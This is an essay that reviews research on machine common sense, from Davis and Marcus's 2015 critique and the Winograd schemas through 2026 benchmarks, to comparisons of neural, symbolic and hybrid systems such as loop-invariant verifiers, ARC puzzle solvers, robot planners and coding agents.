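Researchers need a theory of a subject before they can write down common sense about it. They had a good theory of time, since most everyday reasoning about time reduces to small sets of inequalities. For example, if Mozart was born earlier than Beethoven (b₁ < b₂) and died younger (a₁ < a₂), then he died earlier, because b₁ + a₁ < b₂ + a₂. Davis and Marcus thought researchers were far from a comparable theory of physical processes, plans or personal relations, and had hardly begun on everyday biology or social institutions.

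Situations that look simple can also have a complicated logical structure. In *The Godfather*, the film producer Jack Woltz finds a severed horse's head in his bed, and viewers understand at once that Tom Hagen is threatening him. Adapted from Davis and Marcus's analysis, what they understand is roughly this:

```
Foresees(Hagen,
  Realizes(Woltz,
    ArrangesHead(Hagen,
      purpose: Realizes(Woltz,
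        Refuses(Woltz) → CanHaveKilled(Hagen, Woltz)))))
```

Writing such an expression is easier than writing the rules a program needs to work out what follows from it. For many relations of this kind, nobody knew, even in principle, what correct reasoning would be. Existing theories of knowledge could handle a poker game, where it is reasonable to assume every player can think the situation through completely, but not a teacher working out what her students fail to understand.

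A third difficulty is that common sense nearly always involves plausible reasoning, where the conclusion is reasonable but not guaranteed. Viewers of the horse's head scene, for example, can't be certain of their interpretation. People reason from typical cases, similar cases, unreliable reports and the absence of information. Logicians and statisticians had theories of several of these kinds of reasoning, including the nonmonotonic logics that developed around frames, but no account of how to combine them.

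The fourth obstacle is the "long tail". In many subjects, a few cases are very common and a vast number of others are each very rare. The phrase "of the year" is common, while "moldy blueberry soda" is just as easy to understand but had no Google results when Davis and Marcus searched for it. One book review contained at least eight three-word sequences, not counting any with proper names, that Google found nowhere else. Davis and Marcus conjectured that common-sense facts have the same distribution. A robot waiter should not serve wine in a glass with a dead cockroach at the bottom, but few texts mention this and few robots will ever need to know it. A program that learns the common cases will therefore quickly reach a mediocre level and then improve slowly, because the remaining errors are scattered over countless rare cases.

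Finally, it is hard to choose the right level of abstraction. A program presumably has no specific fact about pins and carrots, so it must apply a more general rule about sharp objects. Davis and Marcus asked whether the same rule should also cover nails in wood, a spade in the ground, a finger through a knitted mitten, and a pin in water, where the hole fills in immediately. If it shouldn't, someone has to write a separate rule for each case.

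Davis and Marcus added that work on common sense is harder to justify than software projects that bring benefits at every stage. Because of the long tail of rare cases, a little common sense is of little use, so the benefits may come only after most of the work is done.

Most of these obstacles arise when people have to formulate the knowledge. A network trained on text doesn't need anyone to supply a theory of threats or decide how general a rule about piercing should be. But the long tail limits programs that learn from examples at least as much as it limits people who write rules.

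### What text mining had collected

In 2015 the most ambitious attempts to extract common sense from text used programs that mined the web for facts. Many searched for telltale word patterns. From "pianists such as Evgeny Kissin, Yuja Wang, and Anastasia Gromoglasova", a program can infer that all three are pianists. If another text lists two of them beside Lyubov Gromoglasova, it can infer that she is probably one too. The Probase system used similar techniques to compile 12 million "is a" links among 2.8 million concepts, with 92% accuracy.

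The Never-Ending Language Learner (NELL) began accumulating facts in January 2010, and by January 2015 it held 89 million candidate facts, about 2 million of them with high confidence. The confidence scores were a poor guide to quality. NELL assigned 99.6% confidence to the claim that "louis_pasteur_and_robert_koch" was a scientist, and 100% to the claim that someone identified only as "stephen" had moved to California. It was more accurate at sorting things into categories, but its coverage was uneven. In June 2015 it contained 9,047 instances of "amphibian" and none of "poem".

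Another system, Open Information Extraction, gave 258 answers to the question "What is made of wood?" The top twenty included "furniture" and "chair", but also "this one" and "all". When Davis and Marcus asked what was located in wood, its answers included a cemetery and a law review, because it did not distinguish wood meaning the material from wood meaning a forest. Davis and Marcus found it remarkable that patterns of words could achieve so much, but doubted that such patterns would be enough.

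These programs used statistics to find facts but stored them as short symbolic statements, so Davis and Marcus could look up "poem" and see that nothing was there. Nobody can check a language model's weights this way. A user has to ask the model questions and judge the answers, so the argument about statistical common sense has since relied almost entirely on tests.

### Their criticism of logic

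Davis and Marcus criticized symbolic research almost as harshly. Work on qualitative spatial reasoning, which describes how regions overlap or touch without using exact measurements, had produced more than a thousand papers in over twenty years. They wrote that very little of it connected to any common-sense problem that might ever arise. Logicians had analyzed a dozen variants of a puzzle about children with muddy foreheads, but could not represent the interaction between Hagen and Woltz. Much of this research produced theorems but was never implemented in a program.

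Davis and Marcus credited informal work, such as Minsky's frames, with identifying many kinds of inference, but warned that it could be reduced to striking anecdotes and programs that handled a few examples. Nobody had published a systematic evaluation of Cyc, the largest hand-built collection of common-sense knowledge. Collecting facts from volunteers avoided the worst nonsense of web mining but didn't keep different meanings of a word separate. In the ConceptNet network, "cook" meant both a person and an activity, and both cooks and cakes were listed as useful for satisfying hunger, so Davis and Marcus imagined a well-meaning robot cooking a person as food.

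In the key points of the paper's version for a computing magazine, Davis and Marcus called the existing techniques valuable but wrote that "none by itself is a full solution". They urged researchers to combine them, for instance by using a careful mathematical theory of a subject to interpret facts gathered by a web-mining program. Minsky had reached a similar conclusion but went further, proposing mechanisms for running several representations in one mind, while Davis and Marcus proposed only a direction for research. They had shown gaps in every existing approach, which is a reason to try combinations but not evidence that a combination would fill the gaps.

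They also asked for agreed tests of common sense, since the field had "essentially none at all". It soon had plenty.

### Winograd schemas

Davis had already helped to build one promising test. It was based on a pair of sentences from Terry Winograd's 1972 thesis: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", and the same sentence with "advocated" in place of "feared". Changing that word changes which group "they" refers to. Davis and Marcus used the example in 2015 and wrote that "no purely linguistic clue suffices" to determine which group is meant.

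In 2011, Hector Levesque, who had studied the drawbacks of expressive frame languages in the 1980s, proposed using such pairs as a test. He, Davis and Leora Morgenstern published an expanded version in 2012. In the standard example, "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large", "it" is the trophy. If "large" is changed to "small", "it" is the suitcase. The test uses one sentence from each pair, picked at random. A program that always chooses the most recent noun will be right about one sentence and wrong about the other, so its expected score is 50%. The rules also exclude pairs that word association would solve. For example, they exclude "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast", because "racecar" and "fast" often occur together.

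Kocijan, Davis, Marcus and colleagues (2022) describe how later programs did on the challenge in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. Six programs entered the only formal contest, in 2016, which used 60 pronoun problems. The best, a neural system, scored 58%. Most of the others relied on explicit knowledge, but they contained only the knowledge that the published examples required and did no better than chance on new ones. In 2018, programs based on BERT, an early transformer, still did no better than always giving the most frequent answer. In May 2019, Kocijan reached 72.5% on the standard set of 273 sentences by training a language model further on similar problems. By November, another group had reached 90.1%, compared with about 95% for people.

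Kocijan and colleagues concluded that the challenge had been easy for people and easy to score, as intended, but had failed as a test of common sense. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had predicted as much to Davis in 2011, writing that engineers would find clever brute-force techniques for this one kind of problem without solving understanding. Some of the sentences were also flawed, since simple associations between words were enough to solve 37 of the 273. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired, and people usually repair roofs, not trees. When other researchers tightened the format and the scoring, and controlled for leaks from training data, the scores of existing models fell significantly.

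The flaws don't account for everything. Morgenstern told Communications of the ACM that a vast collection of sentences turned out to contain the statistical information needed to work out pronouns, and that this information "reflects, in a way, some part of the commonsense knowledge that exists". That weakens the contrast Davis and Marcus drew in 2015 between linguistic clues and knowledge of how councils and demonstrators behave. People write about councils and demonstrators, so their choice of words reflects some of that knowledge, and a large enough network can pick it up.

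### The GPT-3 trials

In August 2020 Marcus and Davis tested GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that continued whatever text a user gave it. OpenAI had not given them access, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran their prompts. Marcus and Davis (2020) published all 157 trials in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*. Most of the trials were the same prompts run at two settings. They counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers.

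Some of GPT-3's failures were bizarre. In one prompt, someone absentmindedly pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, can't smell it because of a cold, and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a dining table is wider than a doorway, and GPT-3 suggested cutting the door in half with a table saw. But it sensibly predicted that a pen used to stir hot coffee would start to melt.

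The totals are poor evidence of how often GPT-3 lacked common sense, because Marcus and Davis designed the prompts to be hard. They had also tried the prompts first on a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and dropped every prompt that got a reasonable answer. They called the totals "essentially meaningless" and asked other researchers not to use the collection as a benchmark. Single failures can still show that a model is unreliable, which was their main claim.

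The blogger Scott Alexander later gave an improved version of GPT-3 six of the prompts that the original had failed. It got four right and one wrong, and one answer was questionable. Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, objected that retesting only failures can reveal improvement but not decline. They ran 80 examples and counted 40 successes, 32 failures and 8 flawed answers, so the success rate had risen from 45% to 50%. Some answers had become worse. In 2020 GPT-3 had correctly answered that if two of six frogs leave a log and three join, there are seven, but in 2022 it answered five.

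Davis and Marcus's objection to Alexander is sound, but it also applies to their own collection. They had kept only prompts that one version of GPT-3 had failed, so a later version might do better on them by chance even if it was no better in general. Neither comparison measures progress well. By 2022 they were also grading strictly, counting an answer as a success only if it had no substantial error of content or style. They agreed, however, that the newer version gave far fewer absurd answers and stayed on the subject better.

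### Scores in 2026

Today's best models answer ordinary common-sense questions correctly nearly every time, so most new tests either look for occasional failures or set traps. In November 2026 Google DeepMind released a test of elementary questions, some in text and some with pictures. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a photograph have no steam rising from them. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) published only about a fifth of the test's 544 prompts, which makes the rest hard for models to memorize. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try.

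The prompts come in families of four close variants. When a model had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and variants, the average for the same five models was 85.8%. Random errors alone could explain part of this drop, because a model that is right 97% of the time would get four questions in a row right only 0.97⁴ ≈ 89% of the time. The lower figure therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the models understand one wording and not another, but it matters to anyone who needs the answer to be right every time. Across all 18 models that Kelly and colleagues tested, the gap between how often a model succeeded at least once and how often it succeeded every time ranged from about 8 to 80 percentage points.

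Pictures were the main weak point, accounting for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting models reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text. The 2015 paper looks most current on this point. Davis and Marcus had used a photograph of the cook Julia Child's kitchen to point out how much viewers infer about things they can barely see, such as a table under a tablecloth or a hot-water tap behind a dish rack. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) describes a test of similar inferences. In one question, models were shown a long row of law journals and asked whether two more would fit. Three recent models, among them GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, answered on all three attempts that there was too little space, although the shelf has gaps. Elorian, an AI company, chose which failures to display, so the examples don't indicate how often the models fail.

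Some models still get written trick questions wrong. SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* introduces more than 200 multiple-choice questions about space, time, social situations and deceptive wording. The scores no longer clearly support its title, since nine people averaged 83.7% and Claude Fable 81.9%, and a sample of nine is too small for that difference to mean much. In *BrainBench*, Tang (2026) tested models on 100 everyday trick questions. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 80.3% of the time and answered 74% of the questions correctly in all ten attempts. GPT-4o scored 39.7% and its successor GPT-5.4 scored 70.7%, a large gain in about two years. Tang did not measure how well people do.

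The best-known trick question asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash that is very close by. Many models have recommended walking, which leaves the car at home. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) built a test of 1,145 such traps, including carrying water in a slotted spoon and lighting a lighter 50 meters under water. Each prompt contains numbers that suggest a calculation. The best of twelve models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided 54.8% of the traps, and eight of the twelve avoided fewer than 30%. These figures are low by design, because Wu and colleagues kept rewriting the prompts and selected versions that a strong model failed. They say the test is meant to expose weaknesses, not to estimate how common such failures are in everyday use.

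Wu and colleagues' follow-up experiment is more informative than the scores. They took cases where a model had identified the problem but gone along with the request anyway, and rephrased the question. When they asked only about the underlying fact, without the story or the numbers, four models gave a sound answer in more than 90% of these cases. They concluded that the models had the knowledge but failed to use it. This is convincing for the cases they retested, but less so for cases where a model never identified anything wrong. They left those cases out of the experiment, though they made up 31% of all answers even for the best model.

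Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car-wash question 20 times under each of six conditions. The model was never right without instructions. It was right 30% of the time when Jo added details such as where the car was parked, and 85% of the time when Jo instead told it to set out the situation and the task before answering. The study tested only one question on one model, but it suggests that extra facts mattered less than getting the model to consider what the trip was for.

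These results fit Newell's slogan that representation is knowledge plus access. In 2015, a wrong answer to an easy question seemed to show that the program lacked the relevant knowledge. A model that fails the car-wash question may still contain the fact that a car has to be at the car wash, but in a form that it uses only when the question is worded in certain ways.

### Which of the 2015 claims have held up

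Davis and Marcus's claim that working out who "they" refers to requires more than linguistic clues has held up worst. They also underestimated what training on text could achieve. They described the inferences behind the *Godfather* scene as far beyond anything in AI, but a current language model can explain the scene in detail. That proves little by itself, since people have explained the scene online many times, but models also do well on newly written stories and puzzles. Davis and Marcus expected progress to slow at a mediocre level, but language models went from guessing to near-human scores on Winograd schemas within about a year.

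Davis and Marcus's doubts about reliability have held up better. Small changes in wording still alter models' answers, though the errors are now much rarer, and visual common sense remains patchy. Davis and Marcus allowed that partial success might be very valuable for some purposes. It is less useful in a self-driving car, as Kocijan and colleagues pointed out. In a revised version of their paper that mentions ChatGPT, Kocijan and colleagues still saw "little evidence" that large language models could do common-sense reasoning consistently well. The best models score 96% to 98% on elementary questions, so whether that judgment holds now depends heavily on what "consistently" means.

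Davis and Marcus also said in their 2015 paper that nobody had a theory of personal relations, or a general answer to how broad a rule about piercing should be. Nobody has either now. Language models can nevertheless answer many questions about these subjects, much as people do without such theories. The lack of theories is therefore no longer a barrier to performance, but it is still a barrier to verification, because a proof checker has no agreed premises about making threats or piercing carrots.

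### What a test can establish

A good test score is evidence that a system will answer similar questions well. How far this holds for less similar questions has to be tested, and for common-sense tests the results are disappointing. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) gave 23 openly available models four well-known tests, including WinoGrande, a much larger descendant of the Winograd schemas. They then checked whether the scores predicted performance on eight other tasks that also require common sense, after allowing for the models' size and general ability.

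The scores consistently helped predict performance on only a few of the tasks, mainly stories about characters with false beliefs and stories that require tracking physical events. They poorly predicted how well a model recognized sarcasm, and tests of social knowledge did not predict social tasks particularly well. Revised versions of the tests, with faulty questions removed or the wording changed to defeat memorizing, predicted no better than the originals. The models were smaller and older than today's best, and some of the tasks had fewer than 100 questions, so the result may not carry over to current leading models. Still, it is a reason to distrust any single score labeled "common sense".

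Even if a system generalized perfectly, its score would not show how it stores what it knows. The designers of the Winograd challenge assumed that a program could succeed only by reasoning from knowledge about things like trophies and suitcases, because they imagined people did it that way. Kocijan and colleagues came to regard this assumption as a methodological mistake. Three systems could give the same 273 answers even if one used a formula about sizes, another used a table of memorized answers, and the third was a network with some internal model of containers. More varied questions would show which system had memorized its answers, but might never distinguish the other two.

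Rare cases are a separate difficulty, and the long-tail argument is strong for them. Suppose a robot waiter encounters a cockroach in a glass once in 100,000 drinks. A test of 1,000 drinks drawn at random has about a 1% chance of including at least one such glass. If the robot serves all 1,000 without a mistake, its owner can be 95% confident that its overall error rate is below about 0.3%, but has learned almost nothing about how it handles cockroaches. Testers can add the cockroach deliberately, as Wu and colleagues did with their traps, but they can add only the hazards they have thought of. Such tests show whether the robot handles those hazards, but not how often it will fail in ordinary service, because the testers chose the cases themselves.

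## Experiments that compare neural, symbolic and combined systems

A test score measures a whole system. To learn what one part contributes, researchers have to run the system with and without that part on the same problems, with the same time and information. Few comparisons of hybrid systems meet all these conditions. One that comes close is in software verification, which aims to prove that a program does what it should.

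### Loop invariants

A loop is a group of instructions that a program repeats for as long as some condition holds. It may run any number of times, so nobody can prove it correct by trying every case. Verifiers rely instead on an invariant, a fact that is true when the loop starts and stays true each time it runs. If g is the condition for repeating the loop and ψ is the property to prove, an invariant φ has to meet three requirements:

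```
pre ⇒ φ              φ is true before the loop starts
{φ ∧ g} body {φ}     each run of the loop body preserves φ
φ ∧ ¬g ⇒ ψ           once the loop stops, φ implies ψ
```

No algorithm can find a suitable invariant for every program, but verifiers can often check a proposed one. Pirzada, Parsert and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification*, used this to build VerIBMC, which combines a language model with ESBMC, an existing verifier for C programs. They collected 520 problems and excluded 21 that integer overflow made unsolvable, which left 499. In one of them, y starts with an arbitrary value:

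```
x = 1; y = anything;
while (x <= 10) { y = 10 - x; x = x + 1; }
assert(y < 10);
```

VerIBMC first runs ESBMC on the program as it stands. If the result is inconclusive, a symbolic step lists every simple comparison between two variables, or between a variable and a constant. With v variables and c constants there are at most 6(v² + vc) comparisons, or 60 for this program. ESBMC tests each one and proves x ≥ 1 and x ≥ 0, which are too weak to show that y < 10. VerIBMC calls the language model only after this step. The prompt contains the program and the comparisons that ESBMC has proved, refuted or left undecided, so the model can work on what is missing.

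Suppose the model proposes "y = 0, and either x = 1 or x + y = 11". ESBMC rejects this because y could be anything at the start. VerIBMC splits the proposal, tests the parts separately, discards "y = 0" and keeps the rest. When the loop stops, x is at least 11, so x + y must be 11 and y is at most 0, which completes the proof.

For comparison, Pirzada and colleagues ran a version without the symbolic step or the splitting. The model received no proven fragments, and ESBMC had to accept each proposal whole. They tested five openly available models:

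| Model | Solved without symbolic fragments | Solved with them, best of three runs | Solved with them, average of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 307 | 342 | 336.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 328 | 352 | 350.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 380 | 382 | 381.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 409 | 424 | 423.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 428 | 431 | 429.0 |

Pirzada and colleagues report a headline gain for Llama from 307 problems to 342, but this compares a single run of one version with the best of three runs of the other. Averaging the three runs is fairer and reduces the gain from 35 problems to 29. With averaging, GPT-OSS-120B gains one problem, and Pirzada and colleagues advise against drawing firm conclusions from differences of fewer than ten.

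Most of Llama's gain seems to come from problems that didn't need a language model. The list of simple comparisons solved 75 problems before VerIBMC called any model. Llama then solved 39 fewer problems itself, presumably because many of the easy ones were already solved, so the net gain was 36 under ordinary computer arithmetic. GPT-OSS-120B could produce the same simple fragments without help, so the symbolic step mostly saved it work.

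The other two of the study's four strategies used a prompting method called tree of thoughts, in which the model tries four styles of derivation and continues with the two that yield the best fragments. With this method, the strongest models did slightly better without the symbolic step. GPT-OSS-120B solved 423 problems without it and 421 with it, and GPT-OSS-20B solved 414 without it and 411 with it. These differences are small enough to be chance, so the models probably did about as well without the symbolic step as with it.

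Even the simpler system is a hybrid, because ESBMC still checks every proposal. Across all versions, 65.1% of the problems that models solved took a single round. In the other 34.9%, the checker detected that the first proposal was not enough. The study has no version without a checker, which would have produced guesses of unknown quality.

Removing the language model instead reduces the number of problems solved far more. VerIBMC's symbolic steps alone solved 189 problems, while CPAchecker, the best purely symbolic rival in the study, solved 282. The choice of model also mattered more than the extra symbolic help. The full system solved 89 more problems with GPT-OSS-120B than with Llama, and Pirzada and colleagues concluded that using a stronger model usually helps more than adding symbolic help.

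This comparison is fairly careful. Each version had ten minutes per problem, and with Llama the fuller version finished sooner, in 8.6 hours rather than 10. But the simpler version lacks both the proven fragments and the splitting of proposals, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The problems are also public, so some of the answers may have been in the models' training data. If larger models memorized more of them, the symbolic step would appear to help those models less than it would on new code.

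### ARC puzzles without a neural network

Case and Danger instead left out the neural network in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. Their program, AlexNot, tries to solve ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles meant to test reasoning about unfamiliar problems. Each puzzle has a few pairs of colored grids, "before" and "after", and the solver has to work out the rule that connects them and apply it to a new grid. No two puzzles share a rule, but all the rules draw on ideas familiar to nearly everyone, such as movement, counting and sameness.

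AlexNot searches for a short program that turns each "before" grid into its "after" grid with few errors. Its evolutionary search changes and recombines candidate programs, guided by hand-written pattern matchers. It scored 13.33% on the 120 public puzzles, with each puzzle taking 30 seconds of processor time and costing $0.000035.

This score puts AlexNot level with third place in the 2025 contest and well behind first. Case and Danger describe it as on a par with the top three entries, but *ARC Prize 2025 (2026)*, the organizers' technical report, lists those at 24.03%, 16.53% and 12.64%. The contest scores also come from private puzzles that entrants couldn't see, whereas anyone writing pattern matchers can study the public ones. According to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*, the company Poetiq found that many language models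 did significantly worse on hidden puzzles than on public ones.

Case and Danger then combined AlexNot with NVARC, the neural system that won in 2025, and the combined system scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. NVARC won with 24.03%, so AlexNot seems to have added about 7.5 points, or nine puzzles in 120. This estimate is rough because the contest has two hidden sets of puzzles, and the two scores may come from different sets. Between sets of that size, scores can easily vary by five or six points through chance. Combining any two solvers that make different mistakes also tends to help, so a better test of Case and Danger's claim for symbols would also pair NVARC with a second neural system of similar strength and cost.

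Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch for 67 cents (*44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*). It scored only 7% on ARC-AGI-2, but AlexNot scored higher for less money, though its hand-written matchers helped. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that a network with 76 million parameters, also trained from scratch, had reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard by December 2026. That network is tiny by the standards of language models, but it beat the combination of AlexNot and NVARC.

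Large models score far higher than all of these. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% in February 2026 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro scored 83.3% in March, according to a list compiled by IntuitionLabs. Yi-Chia Chen won the 2026 contest with 91.25% on the private puzzles, and Faisal calls ARC-AGI-2 effectively saturated. So leading language models easily beat a hybrid with a hand-built symbolic half on this test of abstract reasoning, but they used vastly more computation than AlexNot and don't produce a short program that encodes the rule they found.

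Case and Danger say that AlexNot's reasoning is entirely readable by people and can be verified. Its programs are explicit, and running one on the example grids shows whether it reproduces them. But several programs may fit the same few examples, and running them on those examples can't show which one matches the hidden rule. Case and Danger's experiments concern scores, confidence and the effect of removing components, and do not test whether people understand the programs.

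### Robots with written plans

A vision-language-action model is a neural network that controls a robot directly from camera images and an instruction. *NS-VLA (2026)* adds a symbolic plan. One part of the system turns the instruction into a list of steps, and a pointer moves to the next step only when its preconditions hold. A neural network still controls the arm, but works on one step at a time.

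On a real robot arm, NS-VLA and an existing model called VLA-Adapter each attempted ten picking, moving and placing tasks ten times, with the objects in random positions. NS-VLA succeeded in 60 of 100 trials and VLA-Adapter in 40. If the trials were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 6 to 34 points, so chance alone probably doesn't explain it. The symbolic plan may not explain all of it either, because NS-VLA also refines its control of the arm through further training on successful attempts. By design, the plan makes no difference for one-step instructions, so any improvement on those must come from something else.

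The robot's designers describe every transition between steps as "certified", but the robot still failed in 40 trials. A rule can make the system wait until it registers a cup as held before placing it, but it can't ensure that the gripper won't drop the cup.

*Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents (2026)* gives the symbolic part a larger role. A neural network that processes images and text explores the surroundings and records where objects are. The system then searches for a plan using rules in PDDL, a language for describing what each action requires and what it changes. For example, slicing a carrot might require a knife in the robot's hand and the carrot on a board. The search includes only actions whose requirements are met. In this setup, open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters outperformed larger models that chose actions directly from images, while generating less text and processing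 fewer images.

Part of the hybrid's advantage comes from the knowledge people wrote into its rules. The direct models have to infer from pictures that slicing needs a knife, while the hybrid is given that rule. The result is a good reason to use a hybrid in a kitchen where someone can write all the rules, but it is weaker evidence that symbolic planning is better in general. A stricter test would give the direct models the same rules in words. If they still chose impossible actions, the benefit would come from enforcing the rules and not just from having them.

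### The same model with and without tools

Comparisons between different systems leave many things uncontrolled. It is simpler to test one language model with and without access to ordinary software. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi collected such results for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. On GDP.pdf, a set of 100 practical tasks involving PDF documents, the model passed 29.8% by itself, 72.7% with an internal harness and 87.6% with Python tools.

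Python lets a model do exact arithmetic and search a long table without skipping a row. It can also let the model extract text from a document or enlarge part of a page, which improves its perception rather than its reasoning. The 58-point rise therefore comes from access to a computer, and only some of it from symbolic calculation.

The gain was much smaller on Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 questions at the limits of expert knowledge. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a web summary of Anthropic's evaluation, reports that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them. The tools included web search, so the model could look up facts as well as run code. The evaluators blocked web pages known to discuss the exam and regraded answers the model had copied from such pages.

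### Other explanations for a hybrid's success

People often put knowledge into the symbolic half that the competing neural system lacks, as they did with the PDDL rules. AlexNot's pattern matchers have the same problem, since their designers knew which ideas the puzzles draw on. VerIBMC is less open to this objection because its symbolic step uses only the variables and constants already in the program, plus six ways of comparing them.

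Differences in computing budget can favor either side. AlexNot's low score is impressive for its price, so a fair comparison with Gemini's score includes cost. But a hybrid may also win because it gets more attempts. In IntuitionLabs' list, Gemini 3.1 Pro rises from 77.1% on ARC-AGI-2 to 95.1% when Imbue's Darwinian Evolver runs it as part of an evolutionary search. The two scores may come from different puzzles, and such a search calls the model many times. To tell whether the search itself helps, one would need to compare it with a simple vote among the model's answers, using the same number of calls.

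VerIBMC solved far more problems than the older symbolic verifiers, but slightly fewer than two other hybrids. On the 366 problems for which Pirzada and colleagues could compare them, its best configuration solved 346, while Clause2Inv solved 356 and LORIS 351. Both of those systems use commercial models over the internet, whereas VerIBMC runs on a local machine. The number of problems solved doesn't measure VerIBMC's real advantage, which is that a company can use it without sending its code to anyone else.

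The choice of task also affects the results. Loops, colored grids and stacking jobs have exact rules that a symbolic program can use. Even within software verification, researchers have tended to pick programs that suit their tools. Pirzada and colleagues used five problem collections, four of them from earlier projects that had restricted the programs to forms their software could read. VerIBMC solved all 133 problems in one of these four. It solved 85 of 154 in the fifth collection, which Pirzada and colleagues deliberately left unfiltered and which includes programs with arrays, pointers and nested loops.

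### Whether better models need less symbolic help

In the invariant study, symbolic fragments helped the weakest model solve 29 more problems and the strongest solve one more. But the benefit didn't depend only on how weak the model was. GPT-OSS-20B gained about 15 problems, although it started well ahead of Qwen2.5-32B, which gained one.

The problem set also limited how much strong models could gain. The models and strategies together solved 437 problems, and GPT-OSS-120B solved 428 without the fragments, so it could hardly have gained more than nine. The pattern is different when gains are measured as a share of the solvable problems each model had left: 22% for Llama, 20% for Qwen2.5-7B, 2% for Qwen2.5-32B, 52% for GPT-OSS-20B and 11% for GPT-OSS-120B. These percentages show no clear trend, and the last rests on a single problem. Harder problems might reveal a benefit for strong models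 that this collection is too easy to detect.

The symbolic part's role probably matters more than the model's strength. Listing simple comparisons supplies ideas that a stronger model can generate itself. Python performs long calculations exactly, which still helped Claude Fable 5 a great deal, although it was among the strongest models of its time. Python may help a better model less on short problems, but people will also give that model longer ones.

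If a future model always proposed a correct invariant, checking its answers with ESBMC would not improve its score. Users would still want the check, because a proof lets them rely on the invariant for a particular program without relying on the model. In an experiment that counts only correct answers, the checker's measured value would fall to zero just when the model became good enough for people to use on important software.

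### Readable notes and hidden reasoning

Nearly all of these experiments measured accuracy, cost or both. VerIBMC also produces a proof for each problem it solves, although up to 14 of the proofs in each total are valid only if whole numbers in a computer have no size limit. None of the experiments measured how well a person could inspect the system's knowledge. A recent comparison on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games with unstated rules and goals, comes closer to measuring this, though its organizers designed it for another purpose.

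ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, compares two ways of running the same model. In the standard setup, Astra can carry forward notes that it chooses to keep as it plays. In the other, an adapter from the model's provider also preserves its earlier reasoning in a form that outsiders cannot read. Astra scored 62.7% with notes and 99.9% with the preserved reasoning, and the second run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the first. The gap was wider when Astra reasoned less, with scores of 38.6% and 98.4% at medium effort. Faisal reports gaps for newer models too, with 70.3% and 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 49.8% and 97.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

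The adapter also preserves more information than the notes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of readability. Readable notes might do as well if the model kept enough of them. Still, a developer who wants the highest score currently has a reason to choose the setup that is harder for outsiders to inspect.

Astra's notes were symbolic in style. ARC Prize found that the model wrote the mechanics of a game as logical rules and invented a compact shorthand to track its state and plan moves. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called this "*extraordinarily* vindicating" after nearly a decade of arguing that AI needs symbolic models of the world. He added that nobody outside knows how robust the ability is, and that little is known about how the system works. The result supports his view that symbols are useful for such tasks, but it gives less support to building them in by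 hand, because a trained network produced these itself.

One of the notes that Marcus reproduces begins "L8: hub q2 (8↓)", which only a reader who knows the game can decode. In the standard setup, such notes are the model's main record of what it learned several moves earlier, so they probably affect what it does next. They nearly meet both of Smith's conditions, since a patient reader can make sense of them and they help to produce the behavior. With the adapter, the model can draw on its hidden reasoning instead, so even if it writes the same notes, an observer has less reason to think that its moves depend on them.

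## Coding agents and proof checkers: combined systems in use

Most people who use a hybrid system today probably use an agent, a language model that works through a task in many steps. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026) describes such agents as a model in a loop with planning, memory, tools and control flow. The model chooses nearly every step, and ordinary code, called the harness, carries the steps out. Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a bug. The harness sends the model the request and some of the project's files, and the model replies with a command to run the project's tests. The harness checks whether the programmer allows that command, runs it, and adds the results to the model's next input. The loop continues until the model reports that it has finished or the harness stops it.

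### The leaked source of Claude Code

In 2026 the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, leaked. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus argued that Claude Code was that advance and credited its symbolic half. He wrote that the program centers on a 3,167-line "kernel" called print.ts, much of which is one big if-then conditional with 486 branch points and 12 levels of nesting. He inferred that Anthropic wrote it this way because language models are too erratic for pattern matching that has to be right every time. He wrote that Minsky would have recognized the design instantly, and he took it as "massive vindication" after 25 years of arguing for neurosymbolic AI.

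The leak does confirm that Claude Code is a hybrid in the broad sense. A language model only produces text, so it can't edit a file or run a test unless other software acts on that text. But a commenter on Marcus's essay pointed out that OpenAI had already put simple string matching around GPT-3 to catch objectionable output. If ordinary code around a network is enough, GPT-3 was part of a hybrid system too, and so is nearly every AI product. Being a hybrid in this sense therefore can't explain why Claude Code is so much more useful than GPT-3.

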